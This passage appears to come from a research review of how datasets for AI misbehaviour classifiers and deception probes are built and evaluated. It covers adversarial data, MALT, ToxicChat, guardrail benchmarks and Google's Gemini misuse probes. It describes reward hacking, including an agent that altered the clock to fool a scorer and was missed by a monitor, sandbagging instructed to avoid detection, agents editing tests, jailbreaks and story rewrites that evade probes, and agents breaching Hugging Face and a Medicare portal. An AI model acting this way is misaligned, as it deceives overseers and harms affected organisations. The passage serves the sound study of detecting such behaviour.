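Training on adversarial questions helped RoBERTa on tests that other researchers had collected adversarially, and hurt it on most other data. The results for BERT and ELECTRA followed the same order on the twelve other datasets. But on the adversarial tests, they gained only about 2 and 3 points respectively from training on the random sample, and nothing from training on the successes.

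Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding. That fits the adversarial tests, where models trained on the random sample did at least as well as those trained on the successes. But on the twelve other datasets, removing the unsuccessful questions hurt all three models more than the adversarial writing itself did. Some of this loss may come from bad labels, because a question with a wrong reference answer can also count as fooling the model. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions. Builders of red-team datasets who keep only successful attacks apply a similar filter.

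The writers' incentives help to explain the result. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so writers who saw its answers had a reason to stop asking them. In samples of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of the questions that had fooled BERT. Writers working against BERT also asked more questions that needed arithmetic. DROP, one of the twelve other datasets, was also collected adversarially and tests numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 34.1 on it after training on the questions that had fooled BERT and 24.4 after training on ordinary questions.

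Adding the 23,100 questions on which BERT and ELECTRA had originally trained reduced the drop in performance. RoBERTa's average on the twelve datasets was then 0.7 points lower with the random adversarial sample than with ordinary questions, but still 5.5 points lower with the successes.

These experiments may understate the problem for misbehaviour classifiers. Each set of new questions came from a single process, so the way a question was produced gave no clue to the right answer. When a dataset pools all-harmful sources with all-benign ones, a classifier can infer the right answer from the source.

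### How researchers train deception probes

Research on deception usually varies the instructions given to a model rather than to a person. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) developed the standard method, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

The researcher takes a short factual statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and inserts it as the model's reply to two different system prompts, so the model does not write the statement itself. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. The researcher records the model's activations as it processes the statement, then trains a logistic regression probe on them to tell which prompt came before it. She leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe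 can't simply learn whether the statement is true.

This design avoids many of the shortcuts in pooled datasets, because the subject, the wording and the model are the same in both classes. The prompt is the only difference, but it determines the label. A probe might therefore learn to detect an intention to deceive, or anything else that follows from the word "deceptive" and fits the training examples equally well, such as the model's preparation to play a character.

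According to Natarajan and colleagues, Goldowsky-Dill's probe reached an AUROC above 0.96 on test sets that included sandbagging and concealed insider trading. In the insider-trading scenario, a model playing a trading bot receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The probe was trained on isolated facts but still worked in a story where the model could choose whether to lie. However, it also flagged some completely honest replies.

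### Transfer to other deception datasets

Natarajan and colleagues tried the recipe on ten deception datasets with Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small open model. This time the model wrote the test replies itself, so the experiment also tests whether the recipe carries over from text inserted by a researcher to text the model produced. Several of the datasets come from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The table gives the average over all ten datasets and the results for five.

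| Dataset | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, best targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest of it scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained enough information to separate the classes almost perfectly within a dataset, but a probe trained on instructed pairs often did not capture it, and did little better than chance on sandbagging. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, which may explain some of the difference.

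The right-hand column comes from prompt pairs that target 16 kinds of deception, such as white lies, concealment and forgery. Its scores are biased upward because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best pair for each dataset after seeing the results. The one probe they chose in advance, using a small validation set, averaged 0.721. But luck doesn't explain the whole advantage of targeting. When they chose the best targeted probe on half of a dataset, it was also best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

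They also made a synthetic dataset for each kind of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one on 12 of the 16. In these datasets the model was again instructed to deceive or not, but in different words. The result is therefore evidence that probes transfer between differently worded instructions, and it provides little evidence about deception that no one asked for.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different combinations of prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of facts only 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. These shares depend partly on how much each factor varied, and all the fact sets were collections of short statements. Even so, the prompts used to elicit deception affected performance far more than the subject of the deception did.

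Natarajan and colleagues take this as evidence that probes detect the intent to deceive, but the wording of an instruction could produce the same pattern without that intent. In one of their examples, a prompt casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who should protect the company's reputation, and the model answers a question about the 737 MAX truthfully. The original probe flagged this answer as deceptive, but a probe trained with prompts about overt lies did not. The original probe also flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

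### Whether probes detect lies or instructions

Models do not always lie when told to, so experiments can separate the instruction to lie from the lie itself. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, prompted four sizes of the open model Gemma 3 to answer 1,000 factual questions either honestly or with deliberately false answers. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were correct.

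A probe that detected false statements would do no better than chance at separating these correct answers from honest ones. For the largest model, which has 27 billion parameters, Kumar's probe had an AUROC of 0.998 on these answers and 1.000 on actual lies. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the scores were 0.999 and 0.998. The probe was therefore detecting the instruction or some effect of it. Kumar points out that the effect could be an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out, and an operator might want to know about that. But a probe that depends on traces of an instruction could miss spontaneous deception, which occurs without one.

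A simple classifier that used only the text of the replies scored close to chance, so their wording probably wasn't the main clue. The activations, however, can contain traces of the prompt that never appear in the reply.

Kumar also trained probes on role-play and on MASK. The table shows the AUROC of each probe on the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Trained on | Factual questions | Role-play | MASK |
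|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each probe was almost perfect on its own dataset, but the average score on the other two was 0.42. The score of 0.15 means that the probe usually ranked honest replies in MASK as more deceptive than dishonest ones. Reversing the probe's output would raise the score to 0.85, but an operator would need labelled examples from MASK to know to do this. The exact numbers are uncertain, because another of Kumar's analyses gives the average as 0.60. Transfer was also better in some cases on the 4-billion-parameter model, where the role-play probe scored 0.87 on factual questions and 0.85 on MASK.

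Changes in style alone made the factual-question probe fail. Kumar told the models to answer in eight different styles, such as those of a pirate, a child and a robot. The average AUROC fell to 0.76 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.49 for the largest. Kumar suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully and so overwrite the cues the probe had learned.

Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. On the largest model it scored 0.983, which he presents as evidence that narrow training data caused the collapse. But in this experiment he also moved the probe to a different layer of the model, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. The extra styles therefore added about 0.06, and most of the recovery came with the change of layer. Kumar acknowledges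 that even the improved probe may only have learned to recognise the deceptive instruction in more styles of answer, and he leaves open whether any of these results apply to spontaneous deception.

### Natural and prompted runs in MALT

METR's MALT dataset contains both spontaneous and instructed misbehaviour, on tasks from the same collections. The reward hacking is spontaneous, and nearly all the sandbagging is instructed. At a 5% false alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging.

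Spontaneous misbehaviour was therefore easier to detect in this dataset, but perhaps not because it was spontaneous. A hack usually has to appear in the agent's code to work, whereas an agent can underperform without leaving any sign outside its reasoning. METR had also instructed the sandbagging model not to get caught through its code or outputs. When METR hid the agents' reasoning, the monitors became worse at detecting sandbagging but not noticeably worse at detecting reward hacking, although few of the hacking runs had visible reasoning to hide.

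METR's search probably favoured conspicuous hacks, but monitors still missed some of them. In one run, an agent told to speed up some code instead altered the clock so that the scoring program would measure a thousandth of the elapsed time. A monitor running on OpenAI's o4-mini gave this transcript a suspicion score of 0 out of 10. METR also reports that its monitors failed to flag a few obvious hacks it had found by other means.

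A fair comparison would need the same misbehaviour in both natural and prompted form. METR found no natural examples of most kinds of sandbagging, and telling models to hack did not work very well. HackBench contains both natural and injected hacks, but its published scores combine them.

Instructed datasets also have a selection bias, because they can include only misbehaviour that models carry out when instructed. METR chose its sandbagging model partly for its compliance, and Kumar dropped a planned sandbagging dataset because the models rarely complied. A classifier trained on instructed misbehaviour therefore learns from the most compliant models and the kinds of misbehaviour they will perform.

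METR considers strong performance on MALT neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting real risks. It expects real sandbagging to be subtler than the prompted examples in MALT, and sometimes impossible to detect from a transcript.

### Doubts about what counts as deception

These comparisons assume that researchers can recognise deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that researchers cannot yet reliably recognise the most worrying kind, strategic deception. Chughtai also co-wrote the Goldowsky-Dill study. Strategic deception means systematically trying to create a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. Developers of a detector need examples that they can confidently label as strategic deception or as honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that the existing examples are ambiguous in three ways.

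One ambiguity is whether misleading behaviour is strategic or a reflex. An opossum that plays dead misleads predators without planning to, while a poker player bluffs because she expects it to affect what her opponent believes. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another model that makes the decisions. Its training rewarded favouring certain nationalities but penalised mentioning nationality, and it learned to describe disfavoured applicants more critically. It might have been hiding its reasons from a monitor or might only have acquired a habit of harsh wording. To find out which, researchers would have to change the circumstances, including what the model could infer about its audience, and see whether its behaviour changed to match.

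Role-play creates another ambiguity. In one MASK scenario, the model is a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied in the style of a novel, describing its own posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. MASK would count the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini what job the person who wrote such a prompt probably had, it often answered that the person was an AI safety researcher. It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real users. Smith and colleagues caution that the question itself may have made the model suspicious.

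A model can also give a wrong answer because it is trying to follow an instruction. Smith and colleagues used a multiple-choice question about viruses in which the user claims that a correct answer would help build a bioweapon and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately, so it probably did not mean to deceive the user.

Finally, a prompt may change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. They then found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop the claim, although strong evidence against it could work. If the prompt changed what Gemini believed about itself, its claim to be Qwen was honest. With MASK, by contrast, telling the model that it could stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. A labelling method that compares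 what a model says in two contexts could therefore detect a lie in one dataset and a change of belief in another.

These doubts apply to good results as well as bad ones. The standard training prompts instruct the model to "pretend", and the insider-trading model is playing a bot with an invented personality, so the probe may succeed there because it transfers from one role-play to another. If the model was only acting on a MASK dataset, an AUROC of 0.374 does not necessarily mean that the probe misses deception.

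However, the argument covers only misbehaviour defined by intent. An annotator can see that an agent tampered with a clock without deciding what the agent believed. Smith and colleagues accept that developers can use the visible signs of flattery to measure and reduce it, and limit their claim to strategic deception because a model might work to defeat such measurements.

### Five possible workarounds

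Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. One is to look for statements that the model knows to be false, whatever its purpose in making them. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, and a detector for them could be used with follow-up questions to the model. But the researcher still has to establish what the model believes and decide whether a line in a story counts as a false statement. The detector would also miss a model that misleads using only true statements.

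Labels could instead come from a model's written reasoning. If the model states a plan to mislead someone, the label is usually clear, and Smith and colleagues consider this approach sound for current models, which seem to need written reasoning for complicated deception. But this method labels any deception the model doesn't write down as benign, so the collection would contain no positive examples of silent deception. A detector could then score perfectly by recognising the words that models use when they plan to deceive. If later models deceive without writing out a plan, the detector could stop working and its benchmark score would not show it.

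Researchers can also train a model to lie, or train it on invented documents so that it acquires a known false belief. But training a model to say false things may only give it a reflex, and implanting a belief does not always work. Slocum and colleagues (2025), cited by Smith and colleagues, found that implausible beliefs were especially hard to implant. Researchers still have to test whether the model holds the belief. This is harder if they have also trained it to hide the belief, although they can look for effects on its other behaviour.

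#### Examples from the wild

Agents that act in real or realistic settings offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict what they say. If a coding agent edits a test and then reports that its solution passed honestly, researchers can work out what it knew without relying on a separate conversation. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes a study of 8,600 transcripts of real coding work, which was chosen partly because models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

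Real cases also have more possible explanations than laboratory ones. An agent might wrongly report success because it lost track of its work or had learned that confident summaries earn rewards. Smith and colleagues think many such cases will turn out to be reflexes, and that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all. Searching real transcripts for cases also reintroduces selection bias.

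They nevertheless see practical value in this approach. A developer can specify a behaviour that current models engage in, such as editing tests to pass them, and measure whether a detector finds it. The result would apply directly to that behaviour, even if it provided little evidence about a future model that plans to mislead its developers. This may be the most useful test available to an operator who is mainly worried about today's agents.

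#### Hoping that detectors generalise

The remaining option is to train detectors on simple cases and hope that they also work on strategic deception. There is some support for this. Smith and colleagues note that a direction in a model's activations, calculated from a single pair of prompts, can steer its behaviour reasonably well across many situations. A probe trained on equally simple pairs might generalise just as well. Goldowsky-Dill's results on insider trading are the best example of this kind of generalisation, and even in Natarajan and colleagues' less favourable tests, the original probe reached 0.984 on Convincing Game. Many of the targeted probes also did well on several of Natarajan and colleagues' synthetic datasets, which suggests that different kinds of instructed deception share some signal. For reward hacking, which is easier to label, Quan and colleagues found that training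 on other sources improved a detector's ranking of cases from MALT.

Uneven transfer is evidence against relying on this hope. The same training method gave excellent results on some deception datasets and below-chance results on others, and nobody could have predicted which from the probe's score on its own training source. A real case of strategic deception might resemble either group.

Smith and colleagues object that developers cannot yet test whether detectors generalise, and that pausing a deployment because of a detector's warning would require evidence that the detector works. They don't claim that detectors will fail to generalise. For now, researchers could run partial tests by reducing the instruction step by step, from an order to lie, to a role that gives a reason to lie, to a task in which lying merely helps, and measuring whether the detector keeps working. A sharp decline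 in performance would be a good reason not to rely on the detector for spontaneous deception, but steady performance would still leave spontaneous deception itself untested.

A detector that worked fairly well could also help researchers find better examples. They could check the transcripts it flagged against independent evidence, such as files the agent had changed or how it behaved when they altered its circumstances. This would show how many of the flags were correct. To estimate the miss rate, they would also have to check transcripts the detector had not flagged.

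## Evidence from deployed systems

Users can send a deployed classifier anything, and nobody labels these inputs in advance. Developers have still measured how some classifiers built on collected examples perform on real prompts, starting with the content-moderation tools of 2022 and 2023.

### OpenAI's moderation system

OpenAI couldn't rely on public data for the moderation system that Markov and colleagues described in 2022. Public datasets mostly contained short texts, often from Wikipedia or Twitter. Texts in OpenAI's traffic were usually much longer and often included worked examples for the model to imitate. OpenAI also had difficulty finding any public data for self-harm and extremely graphic violence.

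To measure the mismatch, the team trained a classifier on about 90,000 public examples and tested it on production traffic. They then added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data, and finally 60,000 labelled examples from production. The scores below are AUPRC, which is roughly the average share of flags that are correct as the classifier's threshold is lowered to catch more cases. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing gets a score equal to the share of harmful examples in the test set.

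| Category | Public data | Synthetic added | Production added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.698 | 0.726 | 0.943 |
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Violence | 0.490 | 0.532 | 0.640 |
| Harassment | 0.258 | 0.326 | 0.453 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |

The production examples helped far more than a slightly larger number of synthetic ones, so the improvement did not come from quantity alone. The comparison is less fair for self-harm, because OpenAI seems to have written most of the synthetic examples to correct errors about hate. The self-harm scores are also uncertain. If OpenAI chose the roughly 5,500 test texts at random, only about five would involve self-harm, which made up 0.09% of a random sample of its traffic. If it instead chose them with the help of an earlier classifier, as it did for much of its training data, the test set shared some of that data's selection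 bias.

Some errors came from how researchers had collected the public data. OpenAI's testers found that the classifier gave high hate scores to texts containing a "#". Markov and colleagues think this was because many of the hateful training examples came from academic datasets of tweets. The classifier also sometimes labelled the phrase "all immigrants" as hate, possibly because 17 of the 21 training examples containing it were hateful.

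Unlabelled production texts helped OpenAI mainly when it had no labelled ones. OpenAI tried a training method that discourages a classifier from using features that differ between public and production texts. With 100,000 unlabelled production texts, the method raised the self-harm score of the classifier trained on public data from 0.063 to 0.281. Once the training data included labelled production examples, the method added only 0.011 for self-harm and slightly lowered the score for hate.

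Differences in labelling rules also affected the results. OpenAI's classifier scored 0.797 on hate in the company's own public test set, compared with 0.691 for Perspective, Jigsaw's toxicity classifier. Perspective scored higher on threats in Jigsaw's dataset, at 0.749 compared with 0.614, although OpenAI had trained its classifier on part of Jigsaw's data. The two companies' categories match only approximately.

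### ToxicChat

Outside researchers could not repeat OpenAI's test because OpenAI kept its traffic private. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) published *ToxicChat*, a substitute dataset of 10,166 prompts that people had typed into a public demo of the open chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. About 7% of the prompts are toxic, and just under 2% are attempts to trick the chatbot into producing toxic text.

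Lin and colleagues trained separate copies of RoBERTa, a small language model, on older toxicity datasets and on half of ToxicChat, then tested each copy on the other half of ToxicChat. The table shows the results for the two best older datasets, all six older datasets combined, and ToxicChat. F1 combines precision and recall (the share of toxic prompts caught).

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
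|---|---|---|---|
| RealToxicPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 |
| Six older datasets combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 |

Training on the six older datasets combined gave a lower average F1 than training on either of the best two alone, so more varied training data doesn't guarantee better transfer. ConvAbuse, the best of the older datasets, contains abuse from conversations with AI systems, which makes it more similar to ToxicChat than social-media posts are. However, the F1 of classifiers trained on it varied widely between runs. The combined data was especially poor for detecting jailbreaks. RoBERTa caught 5.1% of them after training on the six older datasets and 83.5% after training on ToxicChat.

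The existing tools that Lin and colleagues tested on ToxicChat missed most toxic prompts. At their recommended settings, OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of them and Perspective caught 2.7%. Lower thresholds would probably have caught more, since the annotators had noticed in a trial that the tools' scores were fairly informative even though the usual thresholds worked badly. ToxicChat also defines toxicity differently from OpenAI. Even so, OpenAI had trained its tool partly on real traffic, so the result suggests that real traffic from one service may not represent another's.

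The performance gap between classifiers trained on older data and those trained on ToxicChat probably overstates what an operator would gain by collecting real prompts. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat at random, so the training and test prompts both reflect the habits of one demo's users.

ToxicChat also has a selection bias. To save work, Lin and colleagues ran the first 7,599 prompts through Perspective and treated the 4,668 with very low scores as non-toxic, without human labelling. In their trial, this rule would have missed one of 48 toxic prompts. With so few cases, the true share of toxic prompts missed could be as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The missed prompts would be those that Perspective scores very low, and a classifier trained on ToxicChat would learn to treat similar prompts as benign.

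### Recent guardrails on the same prompts

Developers still use ToxicChat to represent real traffic. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, an undated comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA, labels it "real traffic" alongside two datasets that people or models wrote for testing. ToxicChat's prompts did come from real users, but they were trying a free demo in 2023, and users of current systems may ask for very different things.

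*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) compares 15 guardrails on ToxicChat and on prompts from Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA safety dataset. Every guardrail did worse on ToxicChat, where F1 ranged from 0.18 to 0.61, than on Aegis 2.0, where it ranged from 0.71 to 0.87. The team develops one of the 15 guardrails, and nobody else has reproduced the comparison.

Part of this drop comes from the low share of toxic prompts in ToxicChat. A guardrail that catches 85% of toxic prompts and flags 5% of benign ones would have an F1 of 0.89 on a balanced test and 0.68 on one where 7% of the prompts are toxic. Contamination could also add to the drop. Oblakov and colleagues found that at least 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 prompts overlapped with their own guardrail's training data, compared with 3.2% for ToxicChat.

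*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing scores across datasets by changing only the training data. It trains one guardrail design on each of three sources and tests every version on all three. WildGuardMix, the third source, mixes synthetic and human-written prompts. The table gives F1 as a percentage.

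| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

The share of toxic prompts is the same throughout the last column, and training on ToxicChat raises the score there by more than 13 points. But the guardrail trained on ToxicChat does worst on the other two sources, so training on real prompts did not make it better in general. A two-week sample of ordinary use probably contains few examples of the unusual attacks that people write for safety datasets.

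The gap on ToxicChat is about half the 29 points that Lin and colleagues found in 2023. The newer training sets consist of requests to AI systems instead of social-media posts, which should help. But Islam and colleagues also used a much larger language model than RoBERTa, and either change could explain the smaller gap.

Thresholds account for some of the low scores. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports both AUPRC, which measures how well a guardrail ranks prompts, and F1 at the usual threshold of 0.5.

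| Guardrail | AUPRC on ToxicChat | F1 on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 90.5 | 69.0 |
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 84.5 | 77.6 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 82.0 | 76.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 63.7 | 30.2 |

Qwen3Guard ranks prompts best but has a lower F1 than NemoGuard and the team's own model, LLaDA-Guard. An operator with labelled traffic could probably raise Qwen3Guard's F1 by moving the threshold. Llama Guard 3 has a poor F1 and also ranks prompts poorly, and moving the threshold can't improve its ranking.

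Even training on ToxicChat doesn't guarantee a suitable threshold. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a guardrail that caught 89.5% of toxic ToxicChat prompts after training on the dataset, but only 54.1% of the prompts it flagged were toxic. These figures give an F1 of about 0.67. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of labelled prompts raised the F1 to 0.75.

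F1 scores from different tests are not interchangeable. Lek and colleagues report an F1 of 0.54 for Llama Guard 3 8B on ToxicChat, while Oblakov and colleagues report 0.30. Differences in how the teams prepared the prompts or interpreted the guardrail's answers may explain this. A developer who quoted the higher available score for one product and the lower available score for a competitor could reverse their ranking.

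### A self-harm detector with too many false alarms

Moderation tools failed on ToxicChat mostly by missing toxic prompts. *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails* (Zhang and Ren, 2025) describes the opposite failure, in which guardrails refuse harmless text. It uses a self-harm detector as an example of guardrails trained on human social media posts. These guardrails do reasonably well on single-subject benchmarks, but in real use they must also judge text written by a language model, on any subject. Their performance then fell so drastically that false refusals made them almost unusable.

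Zhang and Ren considered whether the false alarms came from the wider range of subjects or from the detector responding to differences between human and machine writing. The first explanation would be a failure of overlap for the benign class if the harmless training examples covered few of the subjects that a chatbot writes about.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Developers now try to anticipate such failures before deployment. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Google DeepMind did this for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes a user's prompt, which takes little extra compute because Gemini computes the activations anyway. Requests for help with an attack are difficult to detect because they look much like requests for help with legitimate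 security work, and somewhat like ordinary programming requests.

The team divided their data by kind of prompt and deliberately kept several kinds out of training.

| Kind of prompt | Where it came from | In training | Used to set threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, unrelated to security | User traffic and other Gemini data | yes | yes |
| Short, harmless security request | Security experts | yes | no |
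| Short attack | Security experts | yes | yes |
| Multi-turn, harmless security talk | Synthetic | yes | no |
| Multi-turn attack | Synthetic | yes | no |
| Long, harmless | Coding traffic padded with code | no | no |
| Long attack | Attack request inserted into code | no | no |
| Existing jailbreak | Known tricks applied to short attacks | no | no |
| Attack rewritten as a story | Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | no |

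All nine kinds appear in the test data, but no prompt appears in both training and test. Even the familiar kinds differed somewhat between the two sets. For example, the user traffic came from different Google products, and the unrelated test prompts were all about coding. The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, only 41 of them multi-turn attacks.

When setting the threshold, the team counted a false alarm on an unrelated prompt ten times as heavily as a miss, because attacks are rare in real traffic. The table shows the resulting error rates in percent for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the team prompted to act as a classifier.

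| Test set | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarm rate** | | | | | |
| Short, unrelated | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Short, harmless security | 11.4 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 6.7 | 14.1 |
| Multi-turn, harmless security | 8.2 | 3.3 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Long, harmless | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
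| **Miss rate** | | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.7 | 10.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Multi-turn attacks | 63.3 | 35.9 | 29.3 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Long attacks | 99.1 | 87.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6 | 43.4 | 35.5 | 42.5 | 20.7 |

#### Long prompts

Long prompts hurt the simpler designs the most. The averaging probe scores every token and takes the mean. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and at that length a harmful request of 100 tokens supplies about 0.01% of the scores being averaged. The attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but it still averages over the whole prompt.

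The probe the team chose for further experiments averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so one harmful passage is enough to trigger it, however much code surrounds the passage. Taking the maximum also gives a longer prompt more chances to trigger a false alarm. A related design, which adds up the highest token scores from each of 20 scorers, caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts.

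Training the attention probe on long prompts worked about as well as the new design, but made training cost 22 times as much. So either a better architecture or better data was enough for this particular shift.

Kramár and colleagues excluded 1,711 of 2,147 long attacks from the long-prompt test, leaving 436, because the excluded attacks were derived from short requests that were also in the training data. They also padded attacks and harmless prompts with code in a similar way, so that code alone could not reveal the label. But the remaining attacks are still short requests with code added. A real user's long project might spread the harmful purpose over many passages, and a probe with a ten-token window could miss it.

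#### Conversations and jailbreaks

A better architecture helped less with conversations that become malicious over several turns. The selected probe still missed 26% of them, about twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. The training data included only 41 such conversations, so the probes had little chance to learn the pattern.

The team concludes that broad generalisation takes both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. Their main comparison gives stronger evidence about architecture, because almost all the probes in it learned from the same data. The only change in data was adding long prompts, which also coincided with fewer misses on multi-turn attacks and stories. This fits the conclusion, but it is a single comparison, and the versions trained with and without long prompts also differed in how readily they flagged harmless long prompts.

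The selected probe missed only 2.4% of existing jailbreaks, although none were in its training data, against 8.6% of plain short attacks. Many jailbreaks add strange text to a request, and the probe may have reacted to the strangeness. The test included no harmless requests with the same additions, so it can't rule this out. The team also made the 17,108 jailbreak prompts by applying a list of tricks to a much smaller set of attacks, so many of the prompts are variations on the same attack.

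Attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories got past the selected probe 42% of the time. A separate model had checked that Gemini's replies to these prompts were harmful, so the prompts were still attacks after the rewriting. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

Small differences in the table mean little. Every false alarm rate on harmless multi-turn conversations is a multiple of 1/61, so that test set apparently had 61 conversations, and the selected probe and the attention probe trained on long prompts differ by only four false alarms. The best designs were also statistically indistinguishable overall. The team's single summary score can also hide large failures. The attention probe missed 88% of long attacks, yet its score was 3.5%, compared with 2.6% for the selected probe.

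#### What happened after deployment

Google has put misuse probes into public versions of Gemini, and Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the deployment. They call it successful, but their results come from test sets. The main results don't show how many prompts the deployed probes flag, what share of those flags are correct or how many attacks get through.

The harmless prompts in the test sets include real traffic, so the false alarm rates on them are a reasonable guide to live use, at least for coding. If a few of these prompts were attacks, the probe's correct flags would count as errors, but attacks are probably too rare to change the rates much. The miss rates are a much weaker guide because every attack in the test came from an expert, a synthetic conversation or an automatic rewrite. These rates apply to real attackers only if real attackers write similar prompts.

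### Evaluations built from real conversations

Developers can also test a model's own conduct on real conversations. In late 2025, OpenAI described production evaluations, in which a new model writes the next reply in conversations that users had with an earlier one, and a grader checks the reply for misbehaviour. The prompts therefore have the subjects, length and untidiness of ordinary use. They also contain fewer signs of a test than scenarios that researchers write.

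Such evaluations would be a useful source of training data for classifiers. Any misbehaviour they find is spontaneous, and the benign replies come from the same process, so the prompt's format reveals little about the label. If people labelled a random sample of the replies, selection would not depend on how suspicious a reply looked or whether a user had complained about it.

However, the method can't show how a conversation with the new model would have continued, because the users were responding to the earlier one. It also works better for chat than for agents, since an agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a developer can't safely repeat every real action. Studies of agents' actual work, such as *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, avoid this problem because the actions have already happened, but researchers can study a new model this way only after people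 have started using it.

In both cases a grader still has to recognise the misbehaviour, so it can miss subtle instances, as a model can when screening transcripts for a benchmark.

### How the agent incidents of 2026 came to light

An agent can also cause harm on systems that its developer doesn't monitor, and collecting evidence of that harm then depends partly on the people affected. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a breach of its systems. OpenAI traced the breach to its own agents on 20 July. In August, OpenAI learned that its agents had also accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June.

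A list of known incidents compiled at the end of July would have included the Hugging Face breach but not the Medicare incident, which happened first. The Hugging Face breach became public because the company noticed it and chose to publish. An organisation with poorer logs might never have noticed, and one that feared embarrassment might have kept quiet. Even a reported breach becomes an example of AI misbehaviour only once someone connects it to an agent.

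Incidents found this way, like the reward hacks METR's search found, are likely to be conspicuous. Developers can search their logs for similar cases after an incident, but a search based on a known case mostly finds more of the same kind.

### Misses that nobody counts

An operator who reviews only the cases a classifier flags can't estimate its miss rate. If reviewers confirm 90 flagged cases in a month, they still don't know whether the classifier missed ten others or ten thousand.

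Trends in flags are ambiguous for the same reason. If the number of confirmed cases halves after a developer updates a model, the new model may behave better, or it may misbehave in ways the classifier misses. An operator can tell these apart only by having people check a random sample of unflagged cases, which must be large when misbehaviour is rare. Developers seldom publish the results of such checks, so the miss rates of most deployed classifiers are not publicly known.

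## Trials of remedies

The remedy requiring the least work would be to correct a classifier for bias without collecting new examples. Fomin tried seven such corrections, six on his probes for Llama-3.1-8B and one on those for Gemma-3-27B.

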